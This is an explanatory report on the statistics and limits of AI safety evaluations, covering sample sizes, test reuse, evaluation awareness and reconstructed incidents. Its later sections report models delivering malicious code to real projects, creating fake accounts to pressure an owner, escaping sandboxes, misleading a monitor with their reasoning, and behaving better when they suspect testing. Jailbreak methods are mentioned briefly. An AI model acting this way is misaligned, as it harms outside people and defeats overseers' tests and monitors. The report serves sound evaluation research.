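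Public safety tests involve fewer than 3,000 runs. Bandana Kaur, a researcher at a security company, examined eight of them in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight tests had 2,100 prompts, and the same result there would give a bound of 1 in 701.

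The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where six of 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access. If Anthropic had then repeated 1,000 of those runs under the original conditions, it would have had a 96 percent chance of seeing no incident. It would have needed about 70,500 runs without an incident to be confident that the rate had fallen.

A clean result is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model fails in 1 percent of runs or 0.5 percent. With Kaur's method, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the lower rate is true. But if they want to know whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, a clean result is only about 3 percent more likely under the lower rate, so they learn almost nothing from it. A single failure would be much stronger evidence in this second case, which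 is one reason to take a real incident seriously even after thousands of clean tests.

A bound also applies only to the kind of task that evaluators tested. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety tests with 9,089 questions from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the questions. This is partly because the tests are designed to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. But even if a model never misbehaves on these prompts, evaluators can't use that result to bound how often it misbehaves on ordinary tasks such as bookkeeping.

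### New scenarios or more runs?

Evaluators with time for 1,000 runs can try 1,000 scenarios once each or 100 scenarios ten times each. The first plan gives a more precise estimate of the model's average score.

Let *m* be the number of scenarios and *k* the number of runs of each. Let *B* be the variance between scenarios, which is large if the model does well in some and badly in others. Let *W* be the average variance within a scenario, which is large if the model often behaves differently when evaluators repeat the same task. The variance of the average score is then

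*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula by treating the scenarios as a random sample of all those evaluators could have used. Extra runs shrink only the second term. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. With *B* = 0.04 and *W* = 0.12, the results are as follows.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
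|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.023 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 |

Even an unlimited number of runs of the same 100 scenarios would give a less precise answer than 1,000 scenarios run once.

The same problem affects the rule of three. A developer that runs the same 500 scenarios every night for a year without a failure has 182,500 clean runs, but it has examined only 500 situations. Counting every run would seem to put the failure rate below 1 in 60,000. But if there are other situations in which the model nearly always fails, the developer can be confident only that they make up less than about 0.6 percent of the total, which it could have said after the first few nights.

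How much repetition helps depends on the task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two versions of the instructions. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems, so repeating them changed little. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by 14 percent for the median model and by 23 percent at most. The study used only one kind of task and one setting for the randomness of the models' answers. More randomness would probably make repetition more useful.

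Agents seem to be less consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a test in which one coding agent attempted 32 combinations of task and simulated user five times each. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Running each combination only once would not have shown which half was unreliable. An agent takes many steps, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that a small difference early on can change everything that follows. After an incident, it makes sense to repeat the scenario that went wrong, since a single clean run could easily be luck, as it may have been when Anthropic's research model stopped its attack.

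New scenarios also cost more than extra runs. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs for a fixed budget. In the notation used here it is

*k* = √(*W*/*B* × cost of a new scenario / cost of one run).

If a new scenario costs 100 times as much as a run, the values of *B* and *W* above give *k* = √300, or about 17. With a budget equal to the cost of 10,000 runs, evaluators could afford 85 scenarios with 17 runs each, for a standard error of 0.024. If they ran each scenario only once, they could afford 99 scenarios, but the standard error would be 0.040. An elaborate reconstruction of an incident, which may take experts days to build, is therefore worth running a couple of dozen times, but not thousands of times.

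Some scenarios that look different are nearly the same. Many safety tests contain groups of prompts written from one template, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts in the same group. If each group has 25 prompts and the correlation within a group is only 0.1, Kaur calculates that 100 prompts provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. Interacting agents are a more extreme case. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face break-in were not 1,200 independent trials, because they were reading each other's messages.

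### How a test wears out

All these calculations assume that the developer has not used earlier results to choose or change the model. Developers usually have, because they test models to improve them.

Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a repair on the same 200 scenarios and keeps the version that fails least. If every version really fails 10 percent of the time and their results vary independently, the luckiest one will typically fail in only 5 or 6 percent of the scenarios. The developer would report that it had nearly halved the failure rate, although the true rate had not changed.

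Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect with data that contained nothing to discover. They generated 20,000 examples, each with random values for 10,000 variables and a random label that was equally likely to be one of two values. Half were for training and half were held back for testing. A simulated analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to be related to the label in both halves, and combined them to predict it. No method can be expected to predict such labels correctly more than 50 percent of the time on new examples, but this one was right over 63 percent of the time on the held-back examples. The analyst had already used those examples to pick the variables, so they no longer provided an independent test.

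Their remedy, the "reusable holdout", limits what the analyst learns from the held-back data. The analyst submits each idea to a program that compares its results on the training data and the held-back data. If the two are close, the program only confirms this. If they differ, it gives the held-back result with some random noise added. The held-back data can then reliably answer an enormous number of questions, as long as the two results do not differ too often.

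*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar idea to competitions in which teams repeatedly submit programs and see their scores. Its method shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. This keeps teams from exploiting tiny, accidental improvements. The worst-case error in the published scores grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, compared with roughly the square root of that number under the usual method.

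An outside evaluator could protect a safety test in the same way, by telling the developer only whether a new version was clearly better. But a developer often needs to read the failed runs to understand what went wrong, and can then adjust the model to those particular scenarios. Two sets of scenarios would be better, one that the developer can study in full and another that the evaluator keeps secret and uses only to check the finished repair.

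#### Does this happen in practice?

The best-known attempt to measure the damage from reusing a test found very little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used to compare image-recognition programs for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of older and newer programs on the new sets.

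Accuracy on the new pictures fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their programs to the old pictures, the newest programs should have lost the most, since their designers had had the most time to learn from earlier scores. They generally lost less, and the ranking of the programs hardly changed. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that so much reuse did so little harm because the programs resemble each other. Testing many similar programs gives researchers fewer chances to get a high score by luck than testing many unrelated ones. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in the real competition they examined.

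These findings are a good reason not to assume that a reused test is worthless, but they are less reassuring for safety tests than for image recognition. The ranking of programs held up, which is mostly what researchers comparing them care about, but a safety case usually depends on the failure rate, which changed a lot. The best ImageNet program was wrong on 17 percent of the old pictures and 28 percent of the new ones, even though its rank barely moved. If a developer had set a limit of 20 percent, the program would have passed the first test and failed the second.

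Developers can also adapt to a safety test much more directly than researchers could adapt to ImageNet. Those researchers mostly saw a score, whereas a developer can read a transcript of each failure and train the model not to repeat it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* warns that even in conventional engineering, a system's builders may have tuned it to pass a zero-failure test.

### When every model gets the same score

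A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators learn nothing new by repeating a saturated test.

Saturation is a particular problem for arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, METR's Lawrence Chan says developers had been implicitly relying on low scores to justify releasing their models. One of the tests they used was Lab-Bench, a test of biological research skills released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75 percent on the part about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts. When a model scores that high, its developer needs another argument for safety, such as evidence that its safeguards work. The score does not prove that the model could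 help someone build a weapon, since real laboratory work takes more than correcting instructions.

Tests of good behaviour can also become saturated, when every new model refuses every harmful request. This might mean the models are safe, or that they have learned to recognise familiar wording. Kaur cites published attacks that got past models' refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or turning it into role play. If a model refuses the original requests but answers the disguised ones, another test showing that it refuses the originals provides very little evidence that it is safe.

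A related problem is contamination, in which test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. In a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead a developer to be too cautious. It makes a model look safer than it is when the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

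Secret test questions could address both problems, and Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a simulated market with six AI developers, where language models made some of the developers' decisions. Keeping the questions and their weighting secret brought scores closer to what simulated customers experienced on most tests, but widened the gap on a few. Secrecy can't help if a test measures the wrong thing. Because the companies and customers were invented, the results offer hypotheses about the real market rather than evidence about it.

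### What happened to bank stress tests?

AI evaluation is too new for anyone to know how a decade of routine testing would affect it, but bank regulators have more experience with repeated tests. In a stress test, the US Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether it would have enough capital left to keep operating.

The Federal Reserve ran its first bank stress test in early 2009, during the financial crisis, on the 19 largest American bank holding companies. Ten had too little capital, and they and several others later raised $100 billion. The test became annual in 2011.

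Within a few years, the results had become easy to predict. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared the projected loan losses of the 18 banks that took part every year. The correlation was 0.96 between the 2012 and 2013 projections and 0.99 between the 2013 and 2014 projections, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

In 2014 the Federal Reserve published the results of testing banks against two imagined recessions, and the second scenario added very little information. Each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, so the two could have differed in many ways, but their results were almost the same apart from scale. For example, Bank of America's projected loss rates were a little over 25 percent worse in the harsher recession for every kind of loan.

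The correlations between years in dollar losses overstate the problem somewhat, because a huge bank will lose more than a smaller one in almost any recession. When Glasserman and Tangirala compared losses as a percentage of each type of loan, the correlation was 0.58 for the first pair of years and 0.74 for the second. Leaving out one extreme value raised these to 0.84 and 0.90. The results were still becoming more predictable, but they were some way from perfectly predictable.

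Predictable results may also be correct. A bank's loans change slowly, so its losses in a recession should also change slowly. The tests still force banks to study their risks carefully. Glasserman and Tangirala worry more about how banks respond. Once banks know what the test looks like, they can arrange their business to pass it and take on other risks that it does not detect. Banks may also press for a weaker test if it is expensive and nobody learns much from it.

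#### Did investors still learn anything?

If the results contained new information, bank shares should have moved when the Federal Reserve published them. Glasserman and Tangirala looked at the day after the 2014 announcement and found no significant relationship between a bank's projected losses and the change in its share price.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, disagree that the tests had lost their value. They argue that averaging the price changes across banks is misleading. If prices rise by 3 percent at half the banks because their results were better than investors expected, and fall by 3 percent at the other half, the average change is zero even though investors have learned a great deal. They therefore measured the size of each change and ignored its direction.

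The study covered nine announcements up to 2015 and found unusually large price movements and unusually heavy trading around most of them. The effects were stronger for riskier banks. The study also found no sign that banks had shifted their lending between broad categories in response to the tests, which is some evidence against the worry that banks game them. But the data did not show whether banks had chosen different risks within each category.

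Investors might have been reacting to news about dividends, because the Federal Reserve also used the tests to decide whether banks could pay them. *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) separates reactions to dividend news from reactions to news about a bank's safety. From 2013 to 2019, the Federal Reserve announced results in two stages about a week apart, and only the second could lead it to restrict payments to shareholders. When the first stage showed that a bank had a larger capital cushion than before, its share price tended to rise and the cost of insuring its debt against default tended to fall. Investors apparently thought the bank had become safer, even before they knew whether it could pay dividends.

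On balance, the later studies make a good case that annual stress tests kept providing information for years after they had become routine. Some caution is reasonable because Hirtle, Kovner, Guerrieri and Modugno all worked for the Federal Reserve system, which runs the tests. A market reaction also shows that investors changed their minds, but not that they were right to. Guerrieri and Modugno cite more direct evidence from a study of European stress tests, which found that estimates based on the tests predicted banks' later losses relatively well.

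Bank stress tests are well suited to repetition, though, because each year the banks have new loans and the Federal Reserve writes new scenarios. A developer that reruns the same scenarios on an unmodified model has neither source of new information. The first stress test, which regulators ordered in 2009 in response to a crisis, may also have been the most valuable. In Flannery and colleagues' data, the cost of insuring banks' debt moved significantly around the announcements only in that year.

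Glasserman and Tangirala suggest three ways to make the tests less predictable. Regulators could make the scenarios differ in kind and not just in severity, use many more of them, or model how trouble at one bank spreads to others. All three would suit AI evaluations, and the third resembles testing groups of agents together.

### When is it worth repeating a test?

If neither the model nor its use has changed, evaluators will usually learn more from new scenarios than from old ones, even when a rule requires them to test on a particular date. In some other situations, though, they need to repeat the same test.

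#### The developer has changed the model

To find out whether a new version behaves differently, evaluators should give the old and new versions the same scenarios and compare the results one scenario at a time. Some scenarios are hard for every model, and this comparison cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Under Miller's formula, comparing the versions in pairs halves the variance of the estimated difference if their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing, since it makes a comparison more likely to detect a real difference without extra testing.

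Small changes in rare behaviour are still hard to detect. Kaur estimates that, without paired comparisons, evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. None of the eight public tests Kaur examined is that large.

#### People use the model differently

If a developer gives an old model new tools, such as access to email, repeating the old scenarios with those tools shows what difference the tools make.

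When a model's use grows but its failure rate stays the same, evaluators may not need to repeat the test. They do need to check whether the old upper bound on the failure rate is still low enough, because more use leads to more failures. For example, if a model fails once in 10 million tasks and its use grows from 1 million tasks a month to 100 million, the expected number of failures rises from one every ten months to ten a month.

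#### The developer claims to have fixed something

A repair is one of the best reasons to repeat a test, provided the test often made the original model fail. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. If a repaired version completed 30 runs without doing so, evaluators could be 95 percent confident that its rate in that simulation was below 10 percent. With the original tests, they would need 70,500 clean runs to show any improvement.

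Kaur makes the same point with an invented example. Suppose a team of testers exposes a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable increase ninefold. A standard test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. The team's effort counts as one trial, however many things it tries, because each attempt depends on the ones before it.

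To know that a test catches a problem 90 percent of the time, evaluators have to try it on a model known to have the problem. After an incident, they can use the original model if the developer has kept it in a form they can run. They should test it alongside the repaired version. If the original model now passes too, something has changed in the test, and the repaired model's pass is little evidence that the repair worked. Evaluators should also vary the scenario, since the developer may have fixed only the exact case that went wrong. Even then, a model might behave well only because it has recognised the simulation.

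#### Evaluators want to follow a trend

Evaluators need to reuse some scenarios from year to year to find out whether successive models are becoming more or less likely to hide their mistakes. They should keep these scenarios secret and replace any that leak or that every model passes.

Replacing scenarios can create a false trend. Recht and colleagues copied the ImageNet procedure as carefully as they could, yet accuracy was at least 11 points lower on their new test. If evaluators had switched from the old test to the new one between two models, they might have concluded that image recognition had become worse. Evaluators should therefore run both sets of scenarios on the same model before they retire the old set, so they know how much of any later change comes from the test.

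## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

A model may behave well in a rebuilt incident only because it has recognised the test. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness", and it is a particular problem for propensity evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the leading developers now measure it and find a lot of it in the newest models.

### How do evaluators measure it?

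The simplest method is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works and count the runs in which it mentions a possible test. Evaluators can also ask the model what it thinks the task is for. The two methods can give very different results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Mythos 5 through 100 simulated hacking exercises for UK AISI. The exercises were alignment evaluations, which test a model's conduct rather than its skill. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified a test of alignment.

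The true figure could be higher than 2 percent, because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour. They can also do more and more without writing anything. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. For earlier models that UK AISI had tested, the limit was about 6 minutes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test.

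The 45 percent could be too high, because the question itself may suggest the idea to the model. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Anthropic stopped partway through the record of a real incident and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time. The rate rose to 27 percent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

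A third method examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of six openly available models to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70 percent of the time at the best layer of each model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

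This shows that the models' activations contain some information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use that information. The classifier may also be detecting an incidental difference, such as writing style. Anthropic also uses a tool that describes activations in ordinary English, but warns that its descriptions can include fabrications.

### How common is it in the newest models?

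UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested. The figure would also be less worrying if the model had the same suspicion in nearly all its real work, because it would then have less reason to behave differently in tests.

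In 43 percent of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.2 was judged to have internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic reports this figure in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures of 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools, which show something of a model's internal workings, review each transcript. An AI judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, and those scoring 6 or more counted towards the figure.

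The 43 percent figure therefore uses a stricter standard than the 96 percent figure, and the two come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

The problem is older than these models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested more often as its training went on. The speaker's team had removed examples that mentioned testing from a short training run, but the mentions still increased. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, reports that Anthropic's internal readings suggested awareness of testing in about 29 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected organisations in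 April 2026.

In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Anthropic asks for this in its published guidance for Claude, which allows the model to point out that it may be in a test but asks it to act as if the consequences might be real. In a post, cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for not estimating how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a score of 6 or more shows that awareness shaped a substantive choice, but not whether the model behaved better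 or worse as a result.

A model that thinks its conduct is being judged has a reason to behave better than usual, so a test can underestimate how much it would misbehave in real use. If the model thinks the people and computers around it are simulated, it may behave worse because it thinks no one would be harmed, and the test can then overestimate misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured these two beliefs separately.

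Researchers have tried to test the effect by suppressing the activations associated with being tested, a technique called steering. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that awareness had been improving its results. A similar experiment on another model made it mention testing less often but barely changed how often it misbehaved. The effect seems to vary between models, so evaluators can't apply one correction to every result. Steering may also fail to remove awareness completely, or may change something else in the model.

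Another approach is to change the evidence the model sees, as Anthropic did when it resampled the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the point where the model committed to uploading malicious software. This raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. Counting only what the model wrote would have wrongly suggested a large change in behaviour.

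More recent models may be more sensitive. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Opus 5.5 never attacked when Järviniemi and colleagues tested it in their reconstruction of an incident. After reading the transcripts, they thought its suspicion that it was in an alignment evaluation might partly explain the improvement over earlier Anthropic models. They didn't test this explanation in a controlled experiment, but it fits the Sonnet 4.5 result.

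### Why don't more runs solve the problem?

Suppose evaluators run a model 1,000 times and see no misbehaviour, but the model suspects a test in 96 percent of the runs. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If suspecting a test can change its behaviour, evaluators should base their estimate for ordinary work on those 40 runs. They can then be 95 percent confident only that the model misbehaves in less than about 7 percent of runs where it suspects nothing. If all 1,000 runs had counted, that limit would have been 0.3 percent.

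To get back to 0.3 percent, they would need 25,000 runs. Even that is enough only if they can spot every run in which the model suspects a test, and if the remaining runs resemble real work. If the model always recognises the test, no number of runs will show how it behaves when it doesn't.

The average can also mislead. If the same model misbehaved in 10 percent of the runs in which it did not suspect a test, and in none of the others, its overall rate would be 0.4 percent. A developer could count correctly and still report a rate 25 times too low.

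Redwood Research argues that if a model is good enough at avoiding detection, evaluators should not expect to catch it even if it is seriously misaligned. In principle, evaluators could measure abilities such as recognising tests and use the results to decide how much to trust a clean assessment. A developer could do this before repeating the same test.

#### Capability evaluations have a different weakness

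If a model breaks into a computer during a capability evaluation, it has the skill to do so whether or not it knew it was being tested. Awareness of the test mainly makes failures harder to interpret, because evaluators have to work out whether the model did badly on purpose.

A model that tries too hard can also spoil the result by cheating. UK AISI described a hacking test in July 2026 that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. A high score obtained by cheating is weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure, though the cheating is useful evidence of the model's propensities. The institute built a monitor to count such attempts, but it treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some.

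### Can an incident supply a better test?

After an incident, evaluators can rebuild a situation in which they know the model misbehaved. If the original model behaves perfectly in the rebuilt version, it may have recognised the test.

The most detailed example so far is the July 2026 incident in UK AISI's own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the project's owner to accept it. Mythos 5 had described its real targets as simulated.

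Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt that run from the agent's own summary of its earlier work, stopping just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the owner was a real person and the internet was real. Then they let Mythos 5 continue while another AI model simulated the outside world's responses, and separately asked it about what it was doing.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. If evaluators had only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable, the result would have been very reassuring.

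#### Testing other models

The researchers then wrote the 100 hacking exercises, each with a different scenario, and ran them on eight models. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic had separately built simulations based on its own incidents and the one at UK AISI, and counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action. Four models appear in both sets of results.

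| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did the worst of the four models by a wide margin in both tests, but the tests gave different results for how safe its successors are. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity. Its automated tester also tries to draw out misbehaviour, so Anthropic warns against relying too much on the absolute rates. The tests are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often any of them will attack a real project.

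In UK AISI's test, the newer Anthropic models suspected they were in an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether these models had better propensities or had become better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' improvement.

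Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning in scenarios that the training had not included. But those scenarios were also simulations, so the model might have recognised them as such. Better training and greater awareness of being tested could both have contributed to the reduction, and the published results do not show how much each did.

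The difficulty was even greater for GPT-6 Astra. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the rebuilt incident. They still consider its attacks important evidence, because the exercise did not permit such attacks even if the targets were simulated. Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated while attacking real people.

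#### More than one incident

Anthropic also replayed real incidents from important moments and let several models choose the next step. Opus 5 declined to continue every time from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading malicious software, but it almost never declined from a similar point in the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model. A developer that had recreated only the Mythos 5 incident might have concluded that the problem was fixed in Opus 5.

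These replays put a model in the middle of actions that another model took, and the model may continue those actions partly because it appears to have started them. A full simulation avoids this but requires inventing everything the model sees. An AI writes the messages that supposedly come from humans, and Anthropic notes that these can reveal the simulation by sounding AI-written.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight Claude production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat at its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. The test can therefore catch at least one kind of model that would attack. Without that second result, the first might have meant only that the simulation was unconvincing. Nobody has been able to run the test on the research model behind most of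 the original attack, because OpenAI encrypted that model afterwards.

#### Tests built from ordinary work

Evaluators don't have to wait for an incident to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulating the company's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite its finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal deployment traffic. Evaluators can use that rate as a baseline for their own tests. If a model calls its surroundings simulated in 89 percent of test runs and less than 1 percent of real ones, it can clearly tell the test from ordinary work.

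Ivanov, who developed a set of alignment tests called LURE, reports making them indistinguishable from production data. Ivanov thinks it is acceptable for a model to always suspect a test, as long as it can't tell tests from real work. Such tests would still be useful, because the model would have no basis for behaving better in them than in real work. But constant suspicion could make a model more dangerous if it often dismisses real people as simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

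Evaluators designing tests can use records of ordinary work to see what typical tasks look like, but severe misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in those records. An incident complements them by showing the unusual combination of conditions in which a model did misbehave, such as an impossible task and an unexpected way around it.

### What if future models have read about the incident?

A famous incident may become a poor test over time, because news reports and technical accounts of it can enter the training data of later models. Those models may then recognise a rebuilt version of the incident and the behaviour expected of them. Anthropic has published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers can build on its analysis. Publishing it makes Anthropic's conclusions easier to check, but also makes the details available to anyone who collects training data.

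The objection applies much more to successor models than to the model involved in the incident. Mythos 5 finished its training before the incident, so its training data cannot include it. Evaluators can still use Mythos 5 to check that the reconstruction works, as long as the developer doesn't train it further.

For later models, evaluators can keep what made the original situation difficult and change everything else. In the Mythos 5 incident, the important features were a task with no permitted solution, an open route to outside systems, and mixed signals about what was real. An evaluator could build the same features into an accounting task or a data transfer. Anthropic ran a similar test of whether models would try to get past a sandbox boundary during ordinary software and data work. Mythos 5.1 never tried, but Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs, so its weakness was not limited to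 hacking exercises.

Evaluators could also test a new model on both the public version of an incident and a secret version with the same structure. If the model behaves much better in the public version, it may have learned that example rather than the general lesson. Equally good behaviour in both is more encouraging, though the model could have recognised both as tests. None of the results described here shows how much of the newer models' awareness comes from having read about earlier incidents.

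### What can evaluators learn without another test?

If a model recognises every test that evaluators can build, unpublished records may be more useful than another test. UK AISI and Anthropic let a few of each other's researchers study unredacted transcripts of the July incident, and UK AISI is sharing them with METR for an independent review.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how such access can change a conclusion. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In the review, published on October 20, METR agreed as its best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. METR did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

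METR concluded from examples withheld from the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For this, it needed access to those examples rather than another test of the model. In March, METR had also used an unredacted report from Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026).

Existing records can also reveal weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. Mythos 5's reasoning misled an Anthropic monitor, which flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. This analysis used a completed run, so Mythos 5 had no new test to recognise.

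METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk is low depends on the models lacking certain capabilities. If a later model has them, the same monitoring and alignment evidence will no longer support that conclusion. Outsiders also have to take part of METR's judgement on trust, because they cannot see the examples that made METR more pessimistic about the monitoring.

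## How can a trigger be written so that it stays selective?

Evaluators can sometimes learn more from unpublished records than from another test, so whoever writes a trigger has to decide when a test is worth running. The trigger should let a developer record thousands of incidents but evaluate its models after only a few.

### When is an evaluation worth its cost?

Let *q* be the chance that an evaluation's result changes a decision about the model, *L* the loss that the changed decision would avoid, and *C* the cost of the evaluation. The evaluation is worth doing if

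*q* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/*L*.

If *L* is $50 million and *C* is $500,000, the threshold for *q* is 1 percent. A cost of $500,000 is plausible for a serious investigation, since METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, not counting people's time.

*L* includes only losses that people can still avoid. If a model has already done $20 million of damage and the same thing can't happen again, the $20 million is not part of *L*, because an evaluation can't recover it.

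The main weakness of the rule is that *q* and *L* are guesses. Suppose reviewers think *q* is between 0.5 and 5 percent, and *L* is between $10 million and $200 million. Then *q* × *L* could be anywhere from $50,000 to $10 million, or from a tenth of the test's cost to 20 times that cost. The rule is still useful because reviewers have to name a decision that the test might change. If they can't think of one, *q* is zero, and the test is not worth running however bad the incident was.

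The rule also doesn't account for evaluations that give a wrong answer. If the model recognises the test and behaves well, the developer may lift a restriction it should have kept. A team with no time to spare can't run every evaluation that passes the rule, so it should start with those with the largest *q* × *L* per day of work.

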